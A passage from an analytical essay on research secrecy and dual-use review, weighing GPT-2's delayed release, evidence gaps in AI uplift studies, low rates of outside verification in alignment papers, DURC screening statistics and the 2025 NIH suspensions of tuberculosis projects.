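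A delay of a few months is easier to justify when the concern is misuse than when it is acceleration, because defenders against misuse can often use the time to make repairs.

### Missing evidence about danger

Secrecy also makes it harder to find out whether secrecy is necessary. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio and colleagues, explains that researchers who measured how much an AI model helps people make a real weapon, or who published the results, might accidentally break national security law or the treaties that ban biological and chemical weapons. The results could also be an information hazard. Researchers therefore often test harmless procedures instead, such as making a medicine or growing low-risk bacteria.

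Using substitutes could bias the answer in either direction. If the harmless task leaves out the hardest step in making the weapon, the model will look more dangerous than it is. If the task is so easy that most volunteers succeed without AI, the study will miss help that would have mattered on a harder task. Outsiders can't easily check which error has occurred, because that would require running the dangerous experiment. Governments also classify much of the relevant data, especially on how states use AI. Bengio and colleagues conclude that the gap in the evidence adds to already substantial uncertainty about the size of the risk.

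Laws and treaties would limit this research even without the idea of infohazards, so researchers' own caution does not explain the whole gap. Nobody appears to have measured how much of the gap it does explain. Still, people deciding whether to withhold a result need estimates of uplift, and they will have fewer if everyone who makes an estimate keeps it private.

GPT-2 shows why it helps to make secrecy temporary. In February 2019 outsiders had no proper way to test OpenAI's claim that the full model was dangerous. By November anyone could run the model and judge the claim. If a laboratory never releases its evidence, critics can't check its warning, and the laboratory can't earn much credit for having been right.

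### Checks by outsiders

Advocates of openness expect secrecy to leave more mistakes uncorrected. Navaie has produced some of the few figures on how often outsiders check alignment research. He examined ten papers: four on learning from human feedback, three on attacking and evaluating models, two on interpretability and one on robustness. None cited an outside check of its central claim.

With only ten papers, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 0 to 27.8 percent, so more than a quarter of alignment papers could cite such a check even though none of these did. Navaie argues that the upper limit is low enough to show that the practice isn't common, which is fair if the ten papers are typical. He coded them alone, so nobody has tested whether a second reader would agree with his coding. A study of at least 30 papers with two coders is in progress.

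The pilot does not show that secrecy causes the lack of verification. All ten papers were public, and Navaie didn't compare open research groups with secretive ones. He blames weak incentives, since researchers get little credit for repeating or attacking other people's work. His measure also counts only checks that the paper itself cites, so a later replication by another team doesn't change the paper's score.

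He also found that only one of the ten papers met his standard for transparency and disclosure. This result is closer to the subject of secrecy, but authors may have left out code or data because they were busy, because their employer wanted to protect a product, or because they feared misuse. Nine of the ten papers discussed their limitations in some depth, so their authors were at least willing to admit doubt.

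Some defenders of secrecy think outside checking matters less for alignment than for ordinary science, because they see alignment as a single, difficult engineering project in which a team needs to know only what its own design requires. Small teams do build compilers and computer games in private, but those products have users who report faults, and a faulty game harms nobody. Navaie points out that researchers can't ethically test an AI system until it fails if the failure could be a catastrophe. A closed alignment team would therefore have to find its worst errors before anyone used the system, without most of the people who might have noticed them.

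### Duplicated work and unequal access

The groups that replicated GPT-2 spent time and computing power on a model that already existed. If five of them each spent as much as the Brown students, the total was about $250,000. Some of this spending was useful, because a replication also tests whether the original result holds, and the teams learned how to train large models. Anyone who fears acceleration would see that last benefit as a drawback, because OpenAI's delay gave several more groups a reason to acquire the skill.

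OpenAI also found it awkward to coordinate with other developers while keeping GPT-2 private. It was hard to know whom to contact at another organisation, and the conversations required both sides to speak frankly about systems they considered proprietary. OpenAI wrote a legal agreement for sharing models and gave Cornell, the Middlebury Institute, the University of Oregon and the University of Texas at Austin access to the full GPT-2. They could study propaganda, bias and detection months before everyone else. A student elsewhere with a better idea for a detector would have had to use a smaller model, find the money to rebuild the large one, or wait.

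That student would be worse off today. Few universities can afford to reproduce a leading model, so someone without access must work on an open-weight model that is some months behind or persuade the developer to help, which is probably easier for people who already know its staff. Colleagues who trust each other also share secret ideas that newcomers seldom hear. These harms are plausible, but nobody seems to have counted the projects that researchers abandoned for lack of access.

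### How often reviewers find anything

Better figures exist for formal review than for private secrecy, at least at journals and funders. *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?* (Rappert, 2014) collects figures from several of them.

| Organisation and period | What it screened | Flagged for possible misuse | Rejected for that reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| American Society for Microbiology journals, after 2003 | A sample of 16,000 manuscripts | 3 | Unknown |
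| Nature Publishing Group, 2005 to 2008 | 74,000 biology submissions | 28 | 0 |
| Wellcome Trust, up to 2006 | Grant proposals | 3 | 0 |
| Wellcome Trust, 2009 to early 2014 | Grant applications | 2 | 0 |

The microbiology journals sent about one manuscript in 5,300 for extra review, and Nature's editors flagged about one in 2,600. The Wellcome Trust turned down both of its later applications because of their scientific quality. A Danish agency that licenses work with direct weapons potential had found no DURC publications. Rappert finds these low numbers remarkable because the American government was spending billions of dollars more on biodefence, which should have produced many worrying experiments. The H5N1 papers were a rare exception.

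Reviewers may flag few papers because dangerous research is rare, or because they fail to recognise it. Rappert notes that many scientific bodies thought biologists were largely unaware of how others could misuse their work. The number flagged also depends on the screening method. Sharma and colleagues' language model flagged enough preprints to suggest a rate of about 1 percent for biology as a whole, more than 20 times the rate at Nature. This makes the editors' figures a poor estimate of how much hazardous research exists, although it doesn't prove that they missed anything, because the model used broader criteria and probably scored some harmless papers too high.

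Rappert's figures also predate the American university committees, which began work in 2015. There appears to be no published national count of the projects these committees classed as DURC or changed. The nearest substitute is *Bridging biosafety and biosecurity gaps* (Gillum, Tran and colleagues, 2024), a survey of biosafety and biosecurity staff. Of 520 respondents in the United States, 126 (24 percent) said their workplace did research covered by the DURC policy, 231 said it didn't, and the rest didn't know or didn't answer. Several respondents may have worked at the same university, so the figures are not a count of institutions or projects.

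About half of the academic respondents who answered another question said their workplace also reviewed experiments that the policy did not cover. This is some evidence that formal rules encourage wider caution, although cautious universities might have reviewed those experiments anyway. The survey doesn't show whether the reviews made any experiment safer.

### The price of compliance

The costs of DURC review are no better documented than its benefits. The 2014 policy set a limit of about five months for drafting and settling the plan for a DURC project, but that doesn't show how long the process actually took. *Mapping variation in dual use risk assessments of synthetic biology projects* cites researchers who complain that the policies take too much time, discourage valuable work and still overlook dangerous projects. These complaints are serious, but they are opinions rather than measurements.

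Gillum and colleagues found that institutions with larger biosafety teams were more likely to do research covered by the policy. Large teams may make such research possible, or institutions that do a lot of it may hire more biosafety staff. If large teams do make the research possible, review favours rich institutions, and a small college may avoid a subject because it can't afford the staff to handle the paperwork.

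### The projects suspended in 2025

The most visible harm to research followed President Trump's order of May 2025. NIH told its grantees in June to check their own projects for dangerous gain-of-function work, and it announced that it would end some funding abroad and suspend other projects. In July, Treatment Action Group (2025), which campaigns for research on tuberculosis and HIV, counted more than 40 suspended awards, at least 22 of them on tuberculosis. NIH's deputy director, Matthew Memoli, flagged 172 more in a letter for possible suspension.

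NIH had listed 12 of the tuberculosis projects under the part of the order that concerns resistance to treatment. Treatment Action Group replies that most of the suspended studies used common techniques to study how the bacterium already resists drugs or survives the immune system, and that some were trying to weaken the bacterium. It also cites a *Washington Post* report that Memoli added nearly a dozen tuberculosis studies that NIH's own reviewers had judged safe. The group opposes the suspensions, but its count is specific enough for others to check.

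NIH described the same events differently in a statement that OncoDaily reposted as *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause*. NIH said it had asked staff at its infectious-disease institute for every project that might meet the definition. The staff left out projects they judged not to be dangerous, and Memoli then ordered them to submit the full list for a temporary pause. On this account, the suspensions included projects that only might meet the definition, so their number doesn't show how much of the research was dangerous.

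In September 2026 虎嗅网 reported that the 40 projects were still suspended and that NIH had stopped at least several others. A tuberculosis laboratory that loses its funding for more than a year may also lose its trained staff. ASM and other organisations warned that the suspensions could drive researchers out of the field, but no published figures yet show how many have left.

### Work that nobody starts

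Defenders of review reasonably argue that the numbers may be low because review deters dangerous projects. A virologist who knows that a committee will examine a proposal may choose a safer experiment before writing it. The committee then has nothing to flag, even though its existence changed the research. The low numbers alone therefore can't show whether review deterred dangerous projects or there were few to begin with.

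Critics can use the same argument. Gigi Gronvall, a biosafety specialist at Johns Hopkins, told a journalist in an article translated by 虎嗅网 that researchers can't always predict the result of an experiment, which is why they do it. A cautious scientist facing a vague rule with heavy penalties may give up a harmless project because it might turn out badly. No committee records that decision either, and nobody can name the vaccine or treatment that was lost.

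This problem is worse with private secrecy. Neither MIRI and Conjecture nor their critics can identify the disasters that secrecy may have prevented or the discoveries that other researchers would have made with the withheld ideas.

Researchers could measure some of the deterrence. They could compare the change in grant applications for tuberculosis after the 2025 suspensions with the change for a disease whose projects continued. A larger fall for tuberculosis would suggest that scientists were avoiding the subject. To learn whether the abandoned projects had been dangerous or useful, the researchers would also have to ask scientists what they had decided not to propose.
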